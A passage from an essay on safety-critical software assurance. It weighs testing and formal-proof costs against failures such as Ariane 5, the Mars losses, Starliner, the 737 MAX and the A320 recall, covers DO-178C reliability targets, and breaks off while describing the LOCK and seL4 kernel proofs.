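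Norvig, the only computer scientist on one of the review panels, explained to Seibel how the bug escaped notice. On an earlier mission the program had only written its figures to a log that nobody used for navigation, so engineers classified it as non-critical and did not test it as strictly as critical code. The new mission reused most of the code, but the navigation software now used the log, and nobody had reclassified the program as critical.

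During the flight, engineers noticed that the figures looked slightly wrong. One of them sent an email, but nobody entered the problem in NASA's formal tracking system, where someone would have had to resolve it. JPL assumed that Lockheed Martin, which had built the spacecraft, was dealing with it, and Lockheed Martin assumed that JPL was no longer worried. A NASA release by Isbell and Savage lists the failure board's eight contributing causes, including the lack of a complete end-to-end check of the navigation software.

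Mars Polar Lander disappeared while landing on 3 December 1999. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which NASA set up to examine its failed Mars missions, concluded from extensive tests that the most probable cause was that the jolt of the legs unfolding during the descent made the touchdown sensors falsely register a landing, so the software shut down the engines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, the lander was then about 130 feet up and hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour.

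Engineers had tested the leg deployment before launch, but they had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, so the false signal did not appear. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test, as Warwick reported in the aviation magazine *Flight International*.

The two losses cost slightly more than $300 million. The assessment team found that the missions had been underfunded by about 30 percent from the start. If that means they needed another $90 million, the extra money would have been worthwhile only if it raised their chance of success by at least 30 percent, say from 60 to 78 percent. Whether it would have done so is debatable. Repeating one test would have cost far less. If the lander accounted for half of the $300 million and the repeat cost $500,000, the repeat would have paid for itself by cutting the chance of failure by a third of a percentage point.

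Nobody appears to have made that comparison. Dr. Dobb's' *Failure Analysis* reports that the team found NASA had fixed the schedule, the budget, the scientific requirements and the launch vehicle, so only the risk could change. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Goldin's argument assumes that someone chooses the level of risk that gives the most science for the money, but on the Mars missions the level of risk resulted from what managers had already fixed.

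Goldin accepted responsibility in the speech at JPL, admitting he had "pushed too hard" and had perhaps made failure inevitable. But NASA did not abandon the idea at once. Government Executive's *NASA told to focus on 'better,' not 'faster' and 'cheaper'* (2000) summarises a review led by Tony Spear, Pathfinder's former project manager, which blamed arbitrary cost caps and deadlines for leading managers to cut corners. Another NASA team concluded in 2001 that the principles were "valid if properly applied" and that occasional failures would still occur, Spaceflight Now reported.

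### The first flight of Ariane 5

Europe's new heavy rocket, Ariane 5, first flew on 4 June 1996, carrying four scientific satellites. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. The following account comes mainly from the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). As with Mars Climate Orbiter, the failure began with code that had worked on an earlier vehicle.

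The code ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the measurements to the main computer. Before launch, an alignment program in this system works out which way is down and which way is north. It assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off.

On the previous rocket, Ariane 4, engineers had a reason to keep the alignment program running after liftoff. If controllers stopped the countdown in its last seconds, they could resume it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The program therefore ran for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, including about 40 seconds of flight. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software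 that worked well.

The program calculated the horizontal bias, a value that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, as a 64-bit number. It then converted that number to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 flies much faster horizontally than Ariane 4 early in its flight, according to a copy of the board's findings at Linköping University. The number became too large to fit, and the conversion failed.

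The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that a random hardware fault had caused it and a second unit could take over. But the second unit ran the same software and stopped as well, just as the Shuttle's four primary computers would all have repeated the same bug. The European Space Agency's statement *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the engine nozzles swung to their extreme positions, the rocket veered, and the links between the boosters and the main stage broke, which triggered the rocket's self-destruct system.

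The engineers had analysed the code and found seven variables whose conversion could fail. Protecting a variable takes extra processor time, and they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent, so they protected only four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety.

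Several project partners had agreed to this decision, but the board found no justification for it in the source code, so outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the assumption behind it. The board also found no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against trajectory data. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

The decision was sensible for Ariane 4, because the protection would have used processor time and the chance of needing it was close to zero. Moving the code to a faster rocket raised that chance to near certainty, but nobody repeated the analysis.

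The supplier could have exposed the error on the ground by feeding the unit simulated signals matching Ariane 5's expected flight, but did not, because the specification did not include that flight. Engineers elsewhere used a software substitute for the reference system when they simulated many complete flights. They had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992. The board accepted their technical reasons but thought it risky to rely on the units' record on Ariane 4.

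Common estimates of the loss, including the satellites, range from about $370 million to $500 million. At the lower figure, a $1 million test would have paid for itself if it had reduced the chance of failure by 0.27 percentage points. Switching off the alignment program at lift-off would have cost less.

A formal proof might not have saved the rocket. The supplier had followed its specification, and ESA attributed the accident to "specification and design errors", so a proof of functional correctness could have succeeded. An attempt to prove the absence of run-time errors would have been more useful. The engineers could not have completed it until they either protected the three unprotected conversions or stated a maximum value for each variable. If they had used Ariane 4's speeds to set those values, the proof would have succeeded and the rocket would still have exploded. But the limits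 would have been in writing, and someone preparing Ariane 5 could have compared them with its trajectory.

The board also criticised the project's general attitude that software was correct until it proved to be at fault. It recommended that engineers instead assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. ESA promised to switch off the alignment function after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down after an error, and use real equipment wherever possible in its simulations.

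### Starliner's test flight

Boeing developed the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA. Its first orbital flight, in December 2019, was a test with nobody aboard, so the cost of its failure could also be measured in money.

Starliner's software was supposed to copy the time from the Atlas V rocket that launched it. According to NASA, a coding error made it do so before the rocket had set the correct time. After separating from the rocket, the capsule behaved as if it were at a different point in the mission. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), it missed its planned engine firing and used much of its propellant on unnecessary thruster firings, and ten thrusters failed. The capsule never reached the space station, and Boeing brought it back after two days.

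While Starliner was in orbit, engineers checked the rest of the software for similar trouble. They found a second error, in the sequence for separating the crew capsule from its service module before the return to Earth, and corrected it in time. AFP's *NASA hits Boeing with 80 recommendations before next space test* (2020) reported that the fault could have caused a collision. Radio interference, a hardware problem, also made it difficult for controllers to send commands.

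Boeing acknowledged in February 2020 that it had not carried out full and adequate software tests, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020). Investigators from NASA and Boeing made 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation. One was to run an end-to-end test before every flight, which Boeing had not done before the first, as NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) notes. NASA also promised to improve its own independent checking of the software, the kind of work that the Shuttle programme had tried to cut in 1992.

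Boeing (2020) recorded a $410 million charge for the last quarter of 2019, mainly to cover another flight without a crew. Each percentage point by which extra testing reduced the risk of failure would therefore have been worth about $4.1 million to Boeing. Unlike the developer of the photo app, Boeing had to pay for the failure itself. AVweb's *NASA, Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Review* reports that the company agreed to repeat the flight at no cost to taxpayers. Boeing had a strong financial reason to run the missing test, so it probably skipped it because it badly underestimated the chance of failure.

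Starliner's later problems were mainly in its hardware. In 2021, stuck valves kept the repeat flight on the ground. When Starliner flew again, it reached the station, but three more thrusters failed, according to Aerospace America. The clock error in 2019 could explain that flight's thruster failures, because it had made the thrusters fire far more than planned, but the repeat flight had no such error.

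## Airliner software and the one-in-a-billion target

Starliner was one capsule on one test flight, but airlines can fly thousands of copies of an airliner for decades, with a hundred or more people aboard each. Both *N* × *T* and *L* in the expected-loss rule are therefore very large, so a tiny cut in the chance of failure per hour can be worth a great deal. Regulators, not manufacturers, set a tolerable rate for each kind of failure, and an industry standard specifies how much assurance developers must give the software that could cause it.

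### How consequence sets the effort

Engineers designing an airliner list the ways each function, such as flight control or fuel management, could fail. The function might stop, work wrongly or do something nobody intended. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that stopping is often the least serious. The engineers then put each failure condition in one of five categories, according to its effect. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, require worse failures to be rarer. They also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

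The category determines the software's assurance level, which runs from E (no effect) to A (catastrophic). The levels come from DO-178C, the standard that developers of airliner software normally follow. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, the standard appeared in December 2011 and made only modest changes to the core of its predecessor, DO-178B. Much of the research uses the older version, so the table gives the number of objectives in both.

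| Failure condition | Effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Level | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 1 in 1 billion | A | 66 | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 | 62 |
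| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | Can exceed 1 in 100,000 | D | 28 | 26 |
| No effect | None | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result that the developer must achieve and document. For example, the developer must show that the code complies with the design, or that tests cover every requirement. The standard mostly leaves the choice of method to the developer. At the higher levels, people who did not write the software must do more of the checking. DO-178C requires this independence for 30 objectives at level A, 18 at level B and 5 at level C.

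Level A has only two more objectives than level B. One is to check separately any machine code that the compiler, the program that translates the programmers' code for the computer, has added on its own. The other is a more demanding kind of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

Suppose the software should let the engines' reverse thrust deploy only if the wheels are on the ground *and* the pilot has pulled the lever. Level B requires tests in which the whole decision comes out true at least once and false at least once. Two tests are enough, one with the wheels down and the lever pulled, and one with the wheels up and the lever untouched. But code with "or" mistakenly typed instead of "and" would pass both tests, and the pilot could then deploy reverse thrust in the air. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so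 the tester must also try wheels down with the lever untouched and wheels up with the lever pulled, either of which would expose the mistake.

Rushby thinks MC/DC has two further, less obvious purposes. Because testers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure their coverage on the code, they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are nearly as detailed as the code. Measuring coverage also reveals any code that no such test can reach.

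### Where the billion comes from

The FAA describes a catastrophic failure as one so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby shows how this leads to the number. Suppose airlines fly 100 aircraft of a type for 3,000 hours a year over 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten failure conditions that could be catastrophic. If the whole fleet can afford about one failure in 10 million hours, each of the 100 conditions gets a hundredth of that:

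1 / (10,000,000 × 100) = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

This budget is looser than the FAA's wording. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures over the fleet's life would be one, and the chance of none would be 37 percent.

EASA's guidance derives the same number from past accidents. The previous generation of airliners, which had little software, had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about 10 percent of them. That is one accident from system failure per 10 million hours, and dividing this rate among 100 failure conditions again gives one in a billion. By this reasoning, new aircraft need only be as safe as the old ones.

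Neither derivation includes cost, even to the extent that the British test of gross disproportion does. Fleets have also become too large for either derivation. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft of one family, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 18 million hours a year. With 100 failure conditions at the limit, that fleet would suffer nearly two catastrophic failures a year. Real airliners do much better, so most of their failure conditions must be well below the limit.

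The expected-loss rule suggests that a strict target makes economic sense. At the current American figure per death, the deaths in an accident that kills 150 people represent a loss of $2.13 billion. Cutting the rate of one failure condition from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion prevents 0.09 accidents over 10 million flight hours, which is worth about $190 million. That is 20 times the $9.6 million cost of the extra assurance in the earlier example of a 10,000-line program. For 6,000 aircraft flying for 25 years, the same improvement would be worth about $8.6 billion. The calculation assumes that the extra assurance cuts the failure rate that much, which is doubtful.

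### Why nobody can test for it

The obvious way to check a failure rate is to run the software and count failures. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is *e*^(−λ*t*). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a program failing at rate λ would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving it. If α is the accepted risk of error, here 0.05, the required time is

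*t* = ln(1/α) / λ

To show with 95% confidence that software fails less often than a given hourly rate, a tester must run it without failure for about three divided by that rate, in hours, since ln(20) is about 3. For a rate of one in a billion, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence | Time with 100 computers running in parallel |
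|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Testers can therefore verify the rate for major failures, but not the rates for hazardous or catastrophic ones. Even the 6,000 aircraft would take about 170 years in service to log 3 billion hours, and one failure in that time would restart the count.

In 1993 NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the possible ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in ten billion hours. At that rate a single computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and a group of 10,000 computers running at once would average 114 years before one failed.

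Failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs, so a curve fitted to the data might predict when a program will be good enough. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as bugs were removed. The curve predicted that the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the last bug. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

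Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. With one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. But the teams may find the same parts of the problem difficult and make mistakes in the same places. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Without independence, testers would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which again takes far too long. A test without joint failures can also mislead them, because two versions that fail together once in 10 million hours could run for 100 years without a joint failure and still be far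 short of the target.

Littlewood and Strigini, two software reliability researchers, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time by asking how much confidence a period without failures justifies. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. To give it the same chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer must either have watched it run for a billion hours without failing or have had strong reasons for confidence from the start.

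Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on that work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers now make much longer simulated tests possible, but at such lengths the tester has to worry about whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are correct. They also report that some people had used their argument to defend the standard, reasoning that if nobody can measure the rate, regulators are right to certify software without measuring it.

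### The probability that software is perfect

Under DO-178C, developers provide evidence that the code is correct, but the safety target is a failure rate, and it is not obvious how the evidence shows that the target is met. Rushby (2009) asks in *Software Verification and System Assurance* how the eight objectives that level B added to level C in the older standard could cut the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, and how MC/DC testing could then cut it to 1 in a billion. Tests chosen for coverage are not a random sample of real flights, so they cannot measure a failure rate.

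Rushby's answer builds on an idea of Littlewood's. Assurance work supports a claim that the software may be perfect, meaning it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfection is stricter than correctness, because software that follows a wrong specification is correct but not perfect. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can give the claim a probability. One way to interpret that probability is as the fraction of perfect programs among all those that similar teams with similar methods might have written for the same task. More assurance work should raise that fraction.

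The connection to failures is then simple. A perfect program never fails, so

*P*(failure) ≤ *P*(imperfect) × *P*(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software protecting a reactor is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and require enough random testing to show that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. Aviation regulators in effect set the second factor to 1 by assuming that imperfect software will fail, so the estimated probability of failure depends entirely on the assurance work. If nuclear regulators accepted that such work makes perfection even 90 percent likely, they could reach the same overall probability of failure with a tenth of the testing.

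Estimating the probability that a program is perfect also suits machines with long service lives. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in each hour of flight has a 36 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 6,000 aircraft over 25 years. If a program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1 in 1,000, no matter how many hours it flies.

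Rushby doubts that DO-178B comes close to one in a billion by this measure. Software that had flown far fewer than a billion hours has contributed to several in-flight incidents, so Rushby puts the failure rate of recent software at perhaps 1 in 10 million per hour, or worse. Manufacturers' extensive tests of complete aircraft might by themselves show that imperfect software fails less than once in a thousand. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance that level A software is imperfect. This is a rough estimate built on guesses, but it is 100,000 times the target.

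The idea also suggests where to spend money. Engineers often pair a complex program with a simple monitor that watches for dangerous behaviour and triggers a safe response. They can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs to get the pair's failure rate, for the reason Knight and Leveson found. But Littlewood and Rushby proved that engineers can multiply the complex program's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If both are 1 in 10,000, the pair fails dangerously at most once in 100 million demands. Under industry guidance, a level C program with a level A monitor counts as a level A system, so developers can reserve the most expensive assurance for the smaller program.

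Formal verification is a natural choice for such a monitor, though it does not reduce the probability of imperfection to zero. Rushby thinks the most likely flaw is that the mathematical statement of the requirements does not mean what its writers intended. The second most likely is a mismatch between what they proved and what runs on the machine, and a bug in the proof tool is much less likely than either.

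### What compliance costs

Moy and Ledinot (2013) report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that projects following the standard can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. If an ordinary project spends about as much on testing as on everything else, a project at that extreme costs four times as much as an ordinary one. That is more than Benediktsson's estimate of 1.7 for an industrial safety standard but far below the 25-to-1 ratio in the 10,000-line example. The comparison is crude because "up to seven" describes only the most expensive projects.

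Much of the expense comes from repeated work. Every release needs new evidence, and testers must rerun large sets of tests and sometimes rewrite them. A supplement to DO-178C lets developers replace some of these tests with formal verification, which two French companies had begun doing before the supplement appeared.

Airbus replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs in parts of the critical software on its A380 and A350 airliners and A400M military transport. For each function, an engineer writes down what must be true of the inputs and what the function must then deliver. Another step produces the C code, and a theorem prover tries to show that the code meets the description for every permitted input. Engineers also check that the compiler has preserved the proved properties in the machine code, and they still test how the functions work together and with the hardware. Moy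 and Ledinot say that the method takes less effort overall than testing each function, mainly because the tools can repeat the proofs automatically after a change, but they give no figures for Airbus.

Dassault Aviation reports a modest saving from using proof on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. Its engineers have to show that the software copes with abnormal inputs, and doing this by hand took about a person-month for every release. Now an expert spends about a person-month setting up an analysis that the tools can repeat, so the company saves nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one. An automatic analysis of the range of values each variable can take proves about 85 percent of the few hundred properties, and theorem provers handle the rest. The proofs replaced manual analysis rather than tests, which Dassault had already decided would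 be costly and inconclusive for this purpose.

Some of the practitioners Brugger and colleagues interviewed wanted code that rarely changes, but at Dassault the proofs are worthwhile because the code changes. This is probably because the properties proved at Dassault are simple (90 percent are limits on a value's range), so a proof usually still works after a change with little extra effort.

### Does it save lives?

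Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no one had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. If airliners flew about a billion hours over those two decades, the formula for testing gives a rate of fatal implementation faults below about 3 per billion hours, with 95 percent confidence. This is an impressive record, though the rate is an average over many aircraft types, some with very little software.

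It is less clear how much of the record is due to the standard. *Software Verification and System Assurance* and its 2011 successor both attribute failures mostly to wrong requirements, and Rushby's later paper says that essentially all flight software failures come from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. We would expect this pattern if the assurance work were removing programming errors. The pattern also means that Moy and Ledinot's statement covers only the kind of fault that the standard is best at preventing.

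There had been close calls, too. The National Research Council describes a Boeing 777 that left Perth in August 2005 and warned its pilot simultaneously that it was flying too fast and that it was about to stall. The automatic throttle then made it climb 2,000 feet. An acceleration sensor had previously failed, and the software had recorded the failure but did not check for it after the power was switched off and on. The pilot returned safely. Six months earlier, an engine on an Airbus A340 had lost power on the way to London because faulty logic left a failing fuel computer in control although its backup was working.

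*Why Verify Software?* suggests a controlled experiment as the direct way to show that verification makes software safer, but concedes that it would be expensive. For airliners it would also be unethical, because some passengers would have to fly on aircraft with less assurance. The indirect evidence is incomplete. Rushby lists other reasons for the good safety record: investigators study every accident and incident, designs change slowly, and the few companies involved have long experience. Littlewood and Strigini complain that there was still little hard evidence after 20 years that the recommended practices work. Assurance plausibly prevents fatal programming errors, but nobody can say how many, or whether a cheaper set of objectives would prevent as many.

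Software has also saved lives by making new safety systems possible. Warning systems that compare an aircraft's position with a map of the terrain have largely ended accidents in which disoriented pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents used to cause half of all aviation deaths. A software standard so costly that manufacturers left these systems out could easily have killed more people than it saved.

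### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The accidents killed 346 people, and in both the software did what Boeing had specified.

The MAX was a new version of an old airliner, with larger engines mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres these engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added a function called MCAS, which turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft carried two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. On both flights that sensor gave a falsely high reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots pulled it back up each time until they lost control.

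A proof of functional correctness would have succeeded, as it could have for Ariane 5. The mistake came earlier, when Boeing assessed the consequences of a failure. It rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and counter it. Had Boeing rated it catastrophic, the ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out relying on one sensor. A higher assurance level alone would not have helped, because even the 71 objectives of level A check software against its requirements.

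The categories depend on people's judgement of how a failure will unfold, including how a surprised crew will react. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what regulators should make of the fact that expensive analyses that find accidents sufficiently improbable are so often wrong. The FAA also depends heavily on manufacturers for this work, and approves some of their employees to check compliance on its behalf. Rushby considers these employees well placed to know the system, though they work for the company they are checking.

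Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA did not let it fly passengers again until November 2020. The crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion directly. The deaths, valued at the current American figure, add another $4.9 billion. If a better design and extra pilot training had cost $1 billion before the first delivery, Boeing and its passengers would have come out ahead as long as this cut the chance of such a disaster by about 4 percentage points. The eventual repair consisted mostly of software changes that made the system compare both sensors, act only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to override it. Boeing had a reason to avoid extra training, because airlines wanted pilots to move from older 737s with as little of it as possible.

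### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the drop within about five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people aboard suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes American accident records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

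Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the weakness was in one model of the elevator aileron computer, which moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail, when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the tail surfaces could move enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. The same day, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site.

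The order covered about 6,000 aircraft. For most of them, engineers only had to reinstall the previous software version, which took a few hours at most (ch-aviation, *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, 2025). About 1,000 older aircraft needed new hardware (Kammel and Philip, *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*, 2025).

If the repair and the lost flying time cost an average of $20,000 per aircraft, the recall cost $120 million. It would break even if, over the remaining life of the fleet, it removed about a 1 in 18 chance of one accident that kills 150 people. An upset had already occurred in flight, so the recall was an easy decision even though nobody knew the failure rate.

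The cause is still in some dispute. American investigators recorded the design of the computer's software as a possible contributing factor, and their investigation was still open when they published a preliminary report in January 2026. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which makes the computer. Their lawyers point out that French investigators mentioned a switch from one computer to the other but not solar radiation. But the French notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, repeats the first American report and describes only what probably happened at that moment. Corrupted data could have caused the switch, so the notice is weak evidence against Airbus's explanation.

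If Airbus is right, a proof about the code might have missed the problem. Proofs normally assume that memory keeps the values the program stores there, but radiation can change them. Engineers have to decide separately how the software should detect and survive corrupted data. The previous version evidently did this well enough for regulators to accept a return to it.

The recall also bears on the question in the title of Bishop's paper *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* If a fault first causes a harmless upset, engineers have a chance to remove it from every aircraft before it kills anyone. The number of accidents then depends on how quickly they respond as well as on the original failure rate. This works only if someone recognises the first failure as a warning and acts on it in time. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the day before the crash,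 MCAS pushed the nose down because of the same false reading. The crew landed safely, and the airline kept the aircraft in service. Even after the crash, the MAX kept flying for more than four months while Boeing worked on a repair.

The FAA published its own version of the order as a final rule in January 2026. Airlines had reason to be wary of updates as well as old bugs, since L104 was itself an update. In a study of U.S. medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, cited by the National Research Council, changes made after the software's first release caused almost 80 percent of the software recalls.

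In 2026 the FAA investigated a fault on some 737 MAX aircraft that could disconnect the automatic flight guidance during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. At the start of October, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard* (Johnsson, 2026) reported that the agency did not consider the 737 software issue dangerous. A day later, *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reported that it was only one of many bugs that had led American airlines to avoid updating their flight management software. Both judgements can be reasonable, because a bug can be too mild to endanger an aircraft and still cause an airline more trouble than the new version is worth.

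## Two operating-system kernels with proofs: LOCK and seL4

Airbus and Dassault proved limited properties of parts of their software and published few figures on the cost. Two teams that built operating-system kernels published far more cost figures. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and every other program on the computer depends on it. It has unrestricted access to the machine, so a single bug in it can expose or destroy any data on the machine. Kernels can also be small, and one kernel can serve many products, so they are a promising place to spend money on proof.

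### LOCK's task

Since the 1960s, American military and intelligence agencies have wanted computers that could hold secret and unclassified files together without leaking the secrets. Under the usual rule, which Smith (2001) explains in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, a program working at the secret level may read unclassified files but may never write to them, because it could copy secrets into a file that anyone can open. A hostile program can still get around the rule, for instance by varying the free space on the disk in a pattern that an unclassified program can decode. Ordinary tests cannot rule out such leaks.

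The US government graded secure operating systems from C1 up to A1. An A1 grade required developers to write a formal specification of the security policy and prove that the design obeyed it. In 1987 the National Computer Security Center hired Honeywell to build LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel, to this grade or better. Honeywell later spun off the team as Secure Computing Corporation, which finished the main development in 1992. The programme cost about $23 million.

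LOCK had 115,887 lines of security-critical code. Mathematicians specified the security policy and the behaviour of every facility the code offered, then proved with a computer's help that the design obeyed the policy. They did not prove that the code followed the design. They had tried to write specifications close to the level of the code, but these became too complex for the tools of the late 1980s. For parts of the system, engineers compared the specification with the code by hand.

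### What the formal work cost and found

LOCK was a government contract, so staff had to record their hours by task and auditors checked the records. Software development took 211,391 hours. Writing the security-critical code took 64,448 of them and the formal work took another 37,581, which added 58 percent to the hours spent on that code. All the high-assurance tasks added 26 percent to the programme's software hours. That figure includes 6,582 hours spent checking the encryption software by other methods, and the formal work alone added about 22 percent.

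Smith also recorded which activities found the flaws in the mechanisms that kept secrets from leaking:

| Activity | Share of security flaws found | Share of checking hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the system specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Writing the formal specifications | 25% | 27% |
| Proof | 25% | 8% |
| Matching the formal specifications to the code | 18% | 12% |
| Integration and testing | 11% | 34% |

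Formal specification, proof and matching together found 68 percent of these flaws in 47 percent of the hours. Proof appears to have found many flaws for the hours it took, but it can't begin until someone has written the formal specifications. The table also makes the formal work look more effective than it was, because the testers' hours went on making the whole system run, not just its security mechanisms, and because LOCK was a research project that put proof ahead of testing. Its engineers never systematically tested every kind of access between security levels. When engineers ran such tests on the product that followed, they found numerous flaws.

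If the $23 million is spread over all the hours on the programme, including management and hardware, the formal work cost about $3.5 million, or $30 per line of critical code. Smith notes that leaks can ruin very expensive intelligence systems. If one leak would have ruined a $1 billion system, the formal work would have broken even by cutting the chance of that leak by 0.35 percentage points. LOCK never completed the official A1 evaluation because the young company could not risk the expense, so the full cost of earning the grade would have been higher.

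### The mail guard

By the time the work ended, LOCK had few potential users because it served terminals connected to one shared computer, and military offices had moved to networks of personal computers. The offices ran a separate network for each level of secrecy, and staff often carried disks between them. So Secure Computing spent about $9 million more turning LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, which passes email between secret and unclassified networks. The mail guard went into service in 1994.

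About half of the development effort on the guard went into reliability and speed. The proofs dealt with leaks and did nothing to prevent crashes. Smith reports that LOCK was too unreliable for serious use until engineers had tested it heavily as the guard, which could run for weeks under load.

Over one 90-day period, the guard's developers, testers and formal assurance team reported about 205 flaws. Only 24, or 12 percent (14 percent in Smith's abstract), were of the kind that formal work could detect. The formal team found 39 flaws, including some outside its remit. It used a third to a half as much effort as the testers and found fewer flaws per hour. By Wagner's formula, that matters only if the flaws do similar damage. A leak of secrets is usually worse than a crash, though a mail guard that keeps crashing is also useless.

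A second weakness was that the guard's main program had to bypass the proved mechanism. The guard's job was to pass approved messages from a secret network to an unclassified one, which LOCK's policy forbade. So at first the proof showed only that the mechanism worked except where the guard bypassed it. Later releases extended the policy to cover the guard's job. Smith concluded that formal work is worthwhile only if the formally specified requirements cover enough of what the system must do.

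### How the seL4 proof works

seL4 went further than LOCK by proving the code itself. An Australian team at the research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales began the project in 2004. Their kernel is a microkernel, which does only the minimum that needs unrestricted access to the machine. Device drivers, file systems and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts seL4 at about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, which is roughly a thirteenth the size of LOCK's critical code.

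The main account of the project is by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

- The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, but not how.
- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote it as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it for the theorem prover Isabelle.
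- The C code is the kernel that runs. Programmers wrote it by hand from the prototype so that they could make it fast.

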